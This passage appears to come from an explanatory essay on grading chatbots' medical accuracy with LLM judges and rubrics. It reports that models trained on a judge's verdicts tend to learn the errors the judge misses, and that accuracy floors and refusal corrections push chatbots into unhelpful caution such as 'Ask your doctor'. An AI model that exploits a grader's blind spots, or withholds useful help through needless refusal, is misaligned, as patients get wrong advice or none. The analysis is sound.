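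The floor depends on the accuracy of the check behind it. In 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the reference judges would have refused. The stronger judge that Mahmoud and colleagues used did so in 4.8%. A model trained on a judge's verdicts then tends to learn to make the errors that the judge misses. Checking some facts with a program can help. For example, a program could look up the two drugs in a database of interactions, leaving a rubric to assess the advice. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining checkable and rubric rewards outperformed either alone.

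A minimum standard for accuracy can also make a chatbot too cautious. "Ask your doctor" passes almost any accuracy check but doesn't help someone who has already asked one. Peng and colleagues' correction in favour of justified refusals had a similar side effect on harmless questions. Developers therefore also need a minimum standard for usefulness.

Fiction also needs room for false statements. A novelist may want a ship's doctor who gets the medicine wrong, and a check that failed every false line of dialogue would make the chatbot useless for writing that character. The floor should apply to what the user might act on, and the chatbot could address that in a brief note outside the story. Judging when a user might act on something is harder than checking a drug interaction, and graders will sometimes get it wrong.

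Specialists also have to agree on what counts as accurate. They can agree that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. But physicians often disagree about whether a patient in severe pain should accept some of that risk, which is partly a question of values. A common minimum standard can require the chatbot to state the risk correctly, but it can't determine how much risk is worth taking.
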